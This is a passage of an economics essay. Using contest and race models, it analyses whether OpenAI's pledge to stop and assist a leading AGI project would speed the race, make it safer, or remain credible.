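A gift of computing power may not speed B up if B could have bought the same chips itself. Suppose A stops and gives B chips worth 20. B still wants to put in 25 in total, so it spends 5 of its own money instead of 25, and C still spends 25. If chips are scarce, the gift can speed B up. When B is already using all the chips it can get, worth 25, and A gives it another 24, B's effort rises to 49 and C cuts its own to 21.

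**Staff** are scarce too, and they bring know-how that B may not be able to buy. They probably take longer than chips to become useful, since they have to learn B's systems. Some might prefer to work for C. If A's former employees make B's effort count double and C's count one and a half times, C's chance of winning is 43%, compared with 33% if they help only B.

Staff and chips help a leader most when it is short of one of them. Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, note that an earlier result that alliances never form assumed that allies' efforts were perfect substitutes. They study allies whose efforts complement each other. Suppose progress is the square root of the product of staff and chips. Company A has 9 units of staff and 1 of chips, and company B has the reverse, so each makes progress of 3. Together they have 10 of each and make progress of 10.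 Two companies with 3 units of each would also make progress of 3 separately, but only 6 together.

**Research results** come closest to the multiplier b in the formula. A can share them without losing them, and B can apply them to everything it does. But A can't take them back, and they can leak. If C obtains the same method, B loses its advantage, and B and C again each win half the time with an effort of 25, but each unit of effort now counts double. Total effective effort is 100, twice what it would have been if A had stopped and shared nothing.

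Safety work by A can speed B up, slow it down or leave its speed unchanged. If A runs tests that B would otherwise have run, B can use more of its staff and chips for research. If A runs additional tests and B waits for the results, B slows down. Tests that run alongside B's work without using its resources don't affect its speed unless they reveal a fault that B has to fix.

Help that doesn't speed B up does nothing to hold back C. A's exit has already raised C's chance of winning to a half, and precautions that slow B raise it further. If they reduce the value of B's effort by a fifth, C's chance is 56%. Research help that multiplies the value of B's effort by 1.25 would exactly offset that loss, and help that multiplies it by 2.5 would bring C's chance back down to a third. A might therefore give both kinds of help, on condition that B uses at least some of the extra speed for precautions.

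A may also benefit from strengthening B. In a Blotto game, competitors divide limited resources between several contests. Bloch describes one in which two players face the same adversary in separate contests, and a one-way gift of resources from one player to the other can benefit both. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) finds that transfers can benefit both allies even if they lose part of their value along the way. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) studies a related model in which allies can transfer resources, contests or both, and finds that in some cases only one of these options benefits both allies. If A stops its AGI research but keeps selling products, a stronger B might similarly force C to move resources out of A's market.

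### When the outsider is careless

If A thinks that C is dangerous, it cares which of the other two wins. Suppose that all three are equally able, and that a win by B is worth half the prize to A and a win by C is worth nothing. If A races, it spends 12, B and C spend 24 each, and A's expected payoff is 28. If A stops without helping, it expects 25. If it stops and also makes B's effort count double, without spending anything itself, it expects 33.3. A therefore prefers racing to merely stopping, but prefers stopping and helping to racing if its help multiplies B's effort by about 1.3 or more.

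C may look for allies. Bloch reports that in several models in which alliances make their members more effective, the two weakest players join forces against the strongest. Under the pledge, A joins the leader instead, and this can push the outsiders together. If the outsiders are C and D, a merger between them didn't pay when all four companies were equal. It does pay after A has stopped and made B's effort count double, because C and D then expect only 4 each, while a merged company would expect 11.1. The merger would lower their combined effort from 32 to 22.2, unless it also made them more efficient.

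Like B, C could become more careful to qualify for help. But once B has the help, C no longer has that reason unless A is willing to help both.

Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, shows how an open offer might work. Members of a technological partnership reduce one another's cost of effort, and without such partnerships no alliance in the model is stable. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the threat of exclusion from a partnership that includes everyone can keep all the contestants in a single alliance, which ends the competition. But if B and C both accept A's research help and keep racing, neither gains on the other and the race speeds up. An open offer therefore makes sense only if the precautions it secures are worth more than the time lost.

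A careless outsider also affects whether B can safely slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's disaster model, competition has a limit even with more than two firms. At a certain level of technology, each firm can stop, knowing that the others will see it and stop too. This requires every firm to be known to be rational. When two firms remain and each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both continue until disaster strikes. If B sees C this way, A's help may keep B ahead, but it gives B no reason to expect that C would stop if B did.

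## Whether stopping makes a dangerous race safer

OpenAI wanted time for precautions, so its pledge would work only if it led whoever was about to finish the race to take more care. To test this, economists need a model in which haste can cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

### Trading precautions for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so if the winner chose 0.6, there is a 40% chance of disaster.

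A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. Enmity is therefore another way to express α, the value of the rival's win:

α = 1 − enmity

A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, so has no reason to cut precautions.

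The table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams | α | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

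Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does too. But having fewer teams can increase the risk when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with a maximum capability of 5 and α at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

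Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that knowledge adds to the danger. In every row of their table, the race is safest when the teams have no information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later found, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut safety drastically. In their model, public information is usually less dangerous than private information. These findings matter for a pledge because it is triggered only if somebody finds out who is ahead.

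Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, whereas a pledger can change only its own. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows any capabilities, and only A's α rises from 0 to 0.5. When the model is solved again with unequal enmities, A's precautions rise from 0.5 to 0.78. B's also rise, from 0.5 to 0.68, even though its α stays at 0, because it no longer has to skip as many precautions to keep up. The risk falls from 50% to 28%, and B wins 60% of the time.

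Stopping has a larger effect. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity of the team behind it. If it took more precautions, the second team would gain by undercutting it. Suppose B leads A by 0.2. If A's α is 0, B takes precautions of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If A's α is 0.5, B takes precautions of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If A is bound to stop and no other team is racing, B can take full precautions without risking its win, and the risk is zero.

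A third team, C, removes most of the benefit of A's exit. If C is 0.3 behind B and has an α of 0, the exit lowers the risk only from 80% to 70%. With C in the race, research help from A would reduce the risk further. If it added 0.3 to B's capability, B's lead over C would double and the risk would fall to 40%.

These results favour a pledge for two reasons. Luck determines each team's capability, so no team can rush early on to earn A's exit and help. B also gains nothing from finishing sooner than it needs to, so it uses its whole lead to take more care.

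### Laggards who gamble

A competitor that falls behind may also give up on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk.

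Consider two states that are level and could both wait. Each has an even chance of losing, so waiting costs it half its enmity on average. Using a cautious version now might end the race before the other side wins, but it might also cause a disaster. If the attempt ends the race half the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time, it is worth making when

enmity × 1/2 × 1/2 > 0.05

This holds for any enmity above 0.2. Both will wait only if α is at least 0.8, so moderate goodwill isn't enough to stop them.

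When one side is behind, the danger depends on how badly it wants to win and how good its chances are. A laggard with moderate enmity or little hope of success waits until it catches up. A capable laggard with high enmity gambles with technology it doesn't understand, and the leader may respond by taking more risks. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard draws level. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model.

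If A stopped and B were the only competitor left, B would wait, because it would lose nothing by waiting and would end up with a safe technology. With C still in the race, A's help to B could reduce the danger by putting B so far ahead that C gave up, or increase it by turning C from an equal into a frustrated laggard. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders facing a reckless laggard could reduce the danger by helping either side, but they warn against treating this as a general rule. They think reducing enmity may be more effective.

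Help with safety can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version of the technology available causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, the safest equilibrium is one in which neither side uses the technology while one is behind, and both use a cautious version if they draw level. If it causes a disaster in less than about 17% of attempts, both sides always use the most powerful version they have, and the overall risk can be higher. A small improvement in safety can therefore raise the overall risk by removing the reason for restraint, although a large enough improvement lowers it.

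### How far a lone leader goes

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, even after the firm has stopped. The hazard is the risk per unit of time of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. It depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

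Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Advancing for a moment longer raises all its future profits by some percentage. It also puts all those profits at risk, with a probability given by the hazard. The firm should therefore continue as long as

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard

and stop when the two are equal. The discount rate doesn't affect the answer, because both the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

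This rule gives an upper and a lower bound on how far the technology advances. The upper bound is the point at which neither of two evenly matched firms would continue, even if each thought its rival was about to stop. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

To put numbers on this, let each firm's share of a fixed market be

(1 + t_i) / (2 + t_i + t_j)

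where t_i is its own technology level and t_j is its rival's. This is a Tullock contest in which 1 + t takes the place of effort. The proportional gain from advancing is then

(1 + t_j) / [(1 + t_i)(2 + t_i + t_j)]

Suppose the hazard is 5%. If the firms are level at t, the gain is 1/(2(1 + t)), which equals 5% at t = 9, the upper bound on the stopping point. If the rival is at zero, the gain is 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)), which equals 5% at t = 3, the lower bound. If A stops at 4, B continues until about 6.8, where its gain, 5/((1 + t)(6 + t)), falls to 5%.

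| Level at which A stops | Level at which B stops | Chance of disaster, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 24% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 29% |
| 6 | 7.8 | 32% |
| 9 | 9.0 | 36% |

Without a pledge, both firms go to 9. If A stopped at 4, it would get 39% of the market instead of 50%, and the lower risk wouldn't make up for that loss. A binding promise to stop at 4 would therefore make the race safer than it would be without one, though B would still cover more than half of the remaining distance to 9.

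### What a head start and assistance would change

Fudenberg and Koh model neither a head start nor assistance, so using this example to judge a stop-and-assist pledge goes beyond their paper.

A head start for B changes little, because B's stopping point depends on where A stopped. If A stops at 4 when B is at 6, B still goes on to 6.8. If B has already reached 7, it stops at once. The pledge then removes all the remaining danger, but B has already been through most of the danger by that point.

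Assistance can matter more than stopping itself, and it can raise the risk. Suppose that both firms are at 4 when A stops, and that A's safety researchers halve the hazard, to 2.5%. B then goes on to 10.9 instead of 6.8, further than it would have gone if A had kept racing, and the chance of disaster after A stops rises from 13% to 16%. In this example, A's safety work reduces the total risk only if it brings the hazard below about 0.8%, less than a sixth of its original level. If B instead agreed to stop at 6.8 in return for the help, halving the hazard would cut the risk to just under 7%. A pledger in this position should therefore bargain over where B stops as well as how carefully B works.

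Research help, by contrast, makes B faster. If disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level, the extra speed doesn't change the level at which B stops. B reaches 6.8 sooner and runs the same total risk, but everyone else has less time to prepare.

The effect of stopping also depends on whether A withdraws its products. If it did, and the market were fixed in size, B would have the whole market and nothing to gain from advancing further. In a growing market, B would still have some reason to continue.

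The benefit of stopping disappears if the danger remains after development ends. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm living with a permanent risk has less to protect, so it is restrained by the growth of the risk, not its level. If the 5% hazard in the example continued forever whether or not anyone stopped, B would never stop, and a pledge by A would only give B a larger share of a doomed market. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that a close follower might add to the danger in some races. Its exit would then lower the hazard but could encourage the leader to continue longer.

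### The temptation to stop second

The analysis so far assumes that B knows immediately when A stops. If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the disaster can still happen. Both firms may want to stop, but each would rather the other stopped first.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% per unit of time, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Both firms would be far better off if they stopped immediately. But if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium. If news arrives faster than that, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms stop fairly soon.

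Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, and its rival's trust is the probability that the firm is rational instead. If news takes two units of time on average to arrive, the same figures produce three zones.

| Chance that the other firm is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once or all race for ever, depending on what each expects |
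| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, and two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race for ever |

The percentages are low because the technology in this example is so dangerous. If it were less dangerous, firms would need more trust in each other. In the top zone, if each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4%.

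Faster news doesn't always help. It reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by waiting to see whether the other firm has stopped. When the chance of rationality is about 8%, cutting the average delay below 2.3 units of time eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below 0.6.

A pledge could break this deadlock because A promises to stop first. If B has been racing only because it feared that A would never stop, a rational B will stop once it sees that A has. B no longer has to trust A's character, but it must be able to check that A's laboratories have stopped. A still has to trust B, because A's exit doesn't prevent the disaster if B is a firm that never stops.

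### When a rival's threat keeps the leader careful

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause, slow down and start again. It also adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, which rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once the firm is above it, there is a hazard, which may grow with the gap and lasts through a pause until the threshold catches up.

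The comparison is between racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, and pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind always races. If the leader isn't too far above the threshold, it waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

Suppose that a firm can advance by at most one unit a year and safety by half a unit. Each unit a firm advances raises its own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, each advances half a unit a year more than if both keep pace with safety. Each gains a net 10% per unit, so racing together is worth 5% a year more than keeping pace together. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to safety's pace gives up 20% per unit on half a unit, or 10% a year.

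| Hazard per year | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | No | Yes |
| 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | Yes | No |

Between 5% and 10%, firms that expect a race will race, even though both would prefer to pace. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. Waiting for the rival is worth 0.3396 to the firm and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races. It would wait if it expected the rival to slow down after catching up.

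Patience, a higher hazard and faster progress on safety all favour pacing. If safety advanced by three quarters of a unit a year in the example, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%. This result is more encouraging for safety work than the ones above, provided A starts it while both firms can still respond to it.

The same model, however, gives reason to doubt that stopping makes the race safer. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a firm leaving the race for good, but their profit formula shows how B would behave if A left. B would gain the full 20% from each unit of progress and would no longer fear that A would speed up in reply. Racing would then be worth 10% a year to B, so it would respect the threshold only if the hazard were above 10%. At a hazard of 7%, B would race until disaster struck if A had left, even though the two firms can pace each other safely when both are active.

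In the middle zone, the two firms can keep each other to the threshold by credibly threatening to race forever if either departs from it. A pledger instead promises to stop when its rival pulls ahead, so if B believes the promise, it can race without fear of a response. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, A's exit makes B more careful or leaves its stopping point unchanged, because a less advanced rival gives B less reason to advance. Whether a pledge makes B safer thus depends partly on whether competition pushes B forward or fear of retaliation holds it back.

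Secrecy weakens that fear. AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds.

In the example, with a hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 15%, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 4.7 years. With a hazard of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Below 5%, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the delay, and above 10% they can sustain it however long the delay. The paper suggests that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. This would also help a pledger, because if B's lead were hidden, B could get past the dangerous part of the race before A knew it should stop.

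### Offers to stop if others stop

Leaders of AI companies have more often spoken in favour of slowing down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

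Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a narrower statement in a different session. Hassabis said there that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer a slower timetable. When the moderator said Amodei could just slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with them, but was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their companies.

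Unlike a stop-and-assist pledge, a conditional offer of this kind doesn't reward a rival for getting ahead. It is most useful in the middle zones of Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms will hold back if they expect others to and a public statement might change what they expect. If trust is too low, the offer achieves nothing, because everyone waits for someone else to hold back first. The pledge avoids this problem because the pledger doesn't wait for anyone.

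*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The laggard stops, as under OpenAI's pledge, but the leader helps the laggard rather than the other way round. The laggard therefore has a continuing reason to keep the deal, and the leader can withhold its discoveries if the laggard breaks it.

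By the summer of 2026, the discussion had moved from a single pause to "pacing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after a security incident that had led OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at several leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman and Hassabis soon voiced support. If the tools let companies see one another's progress sooner, they would reduce the delay that makes pacing hard to sustain.

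### Early danger and late danger

A pledge moves effort towards the start of a race, so its effect on safety depends on how harmful early haste is. In the two-stage contest, A's pledge raises combined early effort by 13 and lowers expected late effort by 29.6. A stops two times in three, and the late-effort figure excludes the effort B then puts into finishing the technology.

Suppose danger is proportional to effort, but a unit of early effort may do more or less harm than a unit of late effort. The table shows how much effort B could exert alone in the late stage before the pledge made the race more dangerous overall.

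| Harm from early effort, compared with late effort | Most that B can spend after A stops |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| Equal | 25 |
| Twice as much | 5.6 |
| 2.3 times as much or more | 0 |

If A had kept racing, B would have spent 22.2 in the late stage. If all the danger comes at the end, B could double that figure before the pledge did any harm. If early and late haste are equally dangerous, the pledge makes the race safer as long as B doesn't spend much more than 22.2 in the late stage. If early haste is twice as dangerous as late haste, the pledge makes the race safer only if B cuts its late-stage spending to about a quarter of that figure.

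A's help changes these limits. If it speeds up B's research so that each unit of B's late effort is twice as dangerous, the limits halve. In the case where early and late effort would otherwise be equally harmful, B could spend only 12.5. Help with testing raises the limits if B uses it to work more carefully at the same pace, but not if B responds to each reduction in risk by going further.

OpenAI was worried about "late-stage" development, when a pledge is most likely to help. But OpenAI did not say how B would use the time it gained from A's exit. B might use it to be careful, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or might still hurry because its investors are impatient or a third competitor is close behind.

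## Whether the pledger still wants to stop once a rival is ahead

In the models so far, A cannot break its promise. A real company that reaches the trigger can reconsider what it would gain by continuing to race. If it would then prefer to race, a rival that can predict this has little reason to trust the pledge.

### The gain from racing on

In the two-stage contest, a trailing A with α at zero expects 11.1 if it races on and nothing if it stops. If A values B's win, it gets 100α whether it stops or races on and loses, so only its stake, v, matters:

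v = (1 − α) × 100

Since efforts are proportional to stakes and B's effort counts double, A's chance of winning is

p = v / (v + 200)

and what it gains by racing on instead of stopping is

s = v·p²

Setting α to 0.5 makes v 50, p one fifth and s 2, so A expects 52 from racing and 50 from stopping. Racing brings a gain for every α below 1, so in this model goodwill alone never makes stopping the better choice. The less A cares about winning, the less effort B makes against it, so A always does better with a small effort than with none.

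A larger lead makes the promise easier to keep. If B's effort counted five times as much as A's and A's α were zero, A would gain only 2.8 by continuing to race.

### How much danger it takes

A may also stop because it fears what the race will lead to. Suppose that continued rivalry destroys everything with probability d, however much each side spends. The prize is then worth only 1 − d of its former value to both sides, so both cut their efforts in proportion, and A's expected payoff from racing on falls to (1 − d)(100α + s). If stopping removes the danger, it gives A 100α for certain. A therefore stops when

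d > s / (100α + s)

| Value of the rival's win (α) | A's gain from racing on (s) | Danger above which A stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | Never stops |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4% |

The threshold drops quickly as α rises because a pledger with a higher α has less to gain by winning and more to lose, since ruin would also destroy the rival's success. If A values B's win at a tenth of the prize, it would stop only when the risk of ruin was almost 1 in 2. If it values B's win at half the prize, it would stop at a risk of 1 in 26.

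The analysis so far assumes, optimistically, that A's exit removes the danger. When α is 0.5, A stops only if its exit raises the chance of avoiding disaster by at least 4% of its current level. If that chance is 90% while both race, it has to reach at least 93.6% once B is alone, so A keeps racing if B would still run an 8% risk by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger depends on how far the leader's technology has advanced, so a laggard's exit reduces the danger only if the leader responds by holding back.

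The formula also treats disaster as no worse than getting nothing. A pledger that worries about everyone else would value it much lower. If A treats disaster as a loss of 100, it stops at a danger of 10% even with α at zero, and at about 7% with α at 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms considered losses to society. So a pledger that fears disaster enough can have reason to stop even if it doesn't care about its rival's success. But its investors may care only about the prize, and if they control the decision, the founders' α doesn't matter.

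A shared danger may not restrain companies much while there is still a prize to win. In a calibration by Gan, three racing AI labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination. These figures depend on Gan's assumption about the strength of that contest, which was set so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research.

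### A promise worth making and worth breaking

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it is worth making now but the promiser will prefer to break it when it falls due. The idea comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which is about government policy. One of its examples is patents. Once somebody has invented a product, the public benefits most if anyone can copy it, but inventors who expect this have little reason to invent. A government that always does what is best from today onwards therefore ends up with fewer inventions.

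Precautions by B can take the place of the invention. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that rivalry itself adds no danger. A win by A is safe, but a win by B brings a 10% chance of disaster, which B can eliminate by taking precautions before the race at a cost of 30. A promises to stop if B has taken the precautions and gets ahead.

If A is sure to keep this promise, the combination of safety and A's exit is worth 44.1 to B, more than the 30 B gives up by taking the precautions, so B takes them. This raises A's expected payoff to 50.3, from 49.1 if it makes no pledge and B stays careless. But once B has taken the precautions and pulled ahead, A gets 50 by stopping and 52 by racing on. If B foresees that A will race on, the precautions are worth only 13.2 to it, so B doesn't take them, and A gets 49.1 instead of the 50.3 it would get if it couldn't change its mind.

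Kydland and Prescott's government goes wrong even though it considers the whole future at every step, because by the time it acts, the decisions its promise was meant to influence have already been made. Their other example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody lived there, but people build houses because they expect it to protect them with dams once the houses are up. A law against building there would solve the problem.

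Economists describe this as a choice between rules and discretion. Under a rule, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, policy must follow a plan set in advance, which makes announcements credible. OpenAI's clause begins like a rule, but it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which gives the company discretion over them once its interests have changed.

### When the greater effort always wins

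A competitor that is behind loses nothing by stopping if luck plays no part in the contest. The standard result for an all-pay auction between unequal competitors is that the weaker side's expected gain is zero. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) credit this result to Hillman and Riley. The weaker side stays out with probability (v1 − v2)/v1, where v1 is the stronger side's stake and v2 is the weaker side's.

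Baye and colleagues also show that greater ability has the same effect as a larger stake. If the late stage is an all-pay auction and B's effort counts double, B competes as though the prize were worth 200 to it. With α at zero, A stays out half the time. It spends 25 on average and wins one time in four, so it breaks even, while B expects to gain 50. If A stops, it loses nothing and B gains another 50.

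With a positive α, A still expects the same payoff, 100α, whether it races or stops, so any danger makes stopping the better choice. But A's promise is worth less to B, because A had less reason to race. With α at 0.5, A would stay out three quarters of the time even without the promise, which is worth only 25 to B. Hillman and Riley (1989) used the same effect in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* to explain why so few groups take part in lobbying contests and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake.

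The Tullock contest turns into the all-pay auction as luck matters less. Luck matters less when each side's effective effort is raised to a higher power before calculating its share of the total. A's gain from racing on is 29.3 with a power of one half, 11.1 with a power of 1 (the plain Tullock contest) and 5 with a power of 1.2, and it goes to zero as the power rises without limit. A laggard therefore gives up more by stopping when luck matters more.

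A laggard can also stop without losing anything when the contest involves a little luck. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which such a contest has the same payoffs as one with no luck. Additional competitors complicate matters more. If C is as strong as A, B expects to gain 50 whether or not A stays, since C takes A's place. A pledger that cares a great deal which of its rivals wins may not behave like an ordinary laggard. Klose and Kovenock (2015), in *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, find that the usual equilibrium still holds when competitors care a little about who beats them, but can fail when they care a lot.

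### Reputation and room for excuses

If luck matters enough in research that a laggard could still win, the pledger will keep the promise only if breaking it brings a penalty from outside the race that is larger than s. A fairly small penalty might be enough for a pledger with some goodwill.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that people can gain by giving up their own freedom to choose. He thought staking one's reputation was a powerful way to do this, and sometimes the only way. It works only if an audience can see both the promise and what happened afterwards, and if the reputation will be useful in the future. A company that believes the race will decide everything may not care what anyone thinks of it later, although it will still need customers, staff and governments while the race lasts.

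An ambiguous pledge is easier to break without losing a reputation for keeping promises. A company that wanted to race on could say that the rival was not really "value-aligned", or that its chance of success was still only 45%. If observers have a one in four chance of recognising this as a broken promise, the damage has to be 44.4, not 11.1, to hold back a pledger with α at zero. Schelling advised those making threats to leave as little room for judgement as possible and to tie the commitment to visible acts, and the advice fits promises too. His example was the Marshall Plan, under which the United States said in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies. It had never fixed how much each would otherwise receive, so nobody could tell whether it had kept its word, and a promise to "assist" a rival has the same weakness.

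In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, called the clause "a great start" but asked who would decide whether a project qualified and what its chances were. He suggested that OpenAI make it harder to find excuses by publishing firmer plans, perhaps drawn up with outside experts, on what would activate the commitment and what the company would then do. He more broadly doubted any plan in which a company races now and starts behaving responsibly when the stakes are highest, and a clearer trigger doesn't resolve that doubt.

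### Contracts, staff and steps that are hard to reverse

Schelling points out that a corporation's legal "right to be sued" is really a power to make promises, since nobody would lend to or sign a contract with a company that couldn't be held to its word. A contract with a penalty would use this power, but a one-sided statement of principles that names no beneficiary doesn't obviously do so.

It matters who receives the penalty. Suppose A agrees to pay a charity 20 if it races on after the trigger. That is more than the 11.1 that racing on is worth to A, but A could offer the charity 5 to cancel the agreement. Both would be better off, because the charity gets nothing if A keeps its promise. Schelling noticed this problem with a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. He suggested making such bets with many people, so that it would be too expensive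 to negotiate with them all. A simpler solution for the pledge is to make the penalty payable to B. A's return to the race would reduce B's payoff by 55.6, far more than A could afford to offer for its release. A couldn't name B years in advance, but it could promise the money to whichever project qualified. A would also need to have the money, and a company that has spent everything on the race may have nothing left to pay damages with.

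Employees may enforce the promise. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders couldn't accept a low offer even if they wanted to. A company that recruits people on the strength of its pledge creates a similar constituency. Suppose enough of them would resign over a broken promise to make A's effort only half as effective. A's gain from racing on would fall from 11.1 to 4 with α at zero, and from 2 to 0.6 with α at 0.5. A still wouldn't want to stop in either case, but for an A with α at 0.1, the danger needed to change that would fall from 46% to 23%. But if the staff own shares that would lose most of their value when A stopped, they might prefer to stay and race.

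Some kinds of assistance are themselves commitments. Schelling notes that if two countries agree not to use an island for military purposes, they may have to make it useless to both. A company that has handed its chips to the leader can't easily go back to competing. Research help, like a larger lead, reduces A's temptation to race on.

A still has to want to hand these things over, and dividing the promise into steps may help. A might share its safety research when a rival's chance of success reached 20%, open its laboratories at 35%, and stop at 50%. Each early step would require A to give up little enough that the promise was believable, and would show whether A meant what it said. Schelling recommends this for agreements where neither side trusts the other with anything large, because each then risks only one small contribution at a time.

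Stopping doesn't guarantee assistance either. If A has stopped and no third competitor is left, B will win with or without help, so A's remaining reason to help is to make B's success safer. With α at 0.5, help that lowers A's payoff by 2 is worth giving only if it cuts the risk of disaster by at least four percentage points.

### Payment by the leader

B could pay A to stop. With α at zero, A needs at least 11.1 and ending the race is worth 55.6 to B, so any payment between these amounts would benefit both. With α at 0.5, the range is 2 to 36. A payment above the minimum makes stopping A's best choice at the trigger, without relying on its reputation or goodwill.

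It also removes much of the rush to get ahead that a free pledge causes. Suppose everyone knows from the start that B will pay 33.3, halfway between the two limits when α is zero.

| A's policy if it falls behind | B's early effort | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on | 8.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Stop for nothing | 19.8 | 4.9 | 50.6 |
| Stop for a payment of 33.3 | 7.7 | 33.6 | 49.7 |

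The paid pledge leaves B almost as well off as the free one does, and leaves A far better off than having no pledge. A hardly competes in the early stage, since coming second is nearly as good as leading, and B doesn't need to hurry. However, A would be a less useful check on a careless rival, and firms might enter the race just so that someone will pay them to leave.

A pledger who promises to stop for nothing gives B less reason to offer money, unless B doubts the promise. Whichever side acts first also takes a risk, because A may keep the money and race on, or B may refuse to pay once A has stopped. Regular instalments reduce this risk as long as the remaining payments are always worth more to A than returning to the race. Schelling adds that firms may avoid compensation if it would look like evidence of illegal collusion or if shareholders would misunderstand it.

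### What a pledge reveals about the pledger

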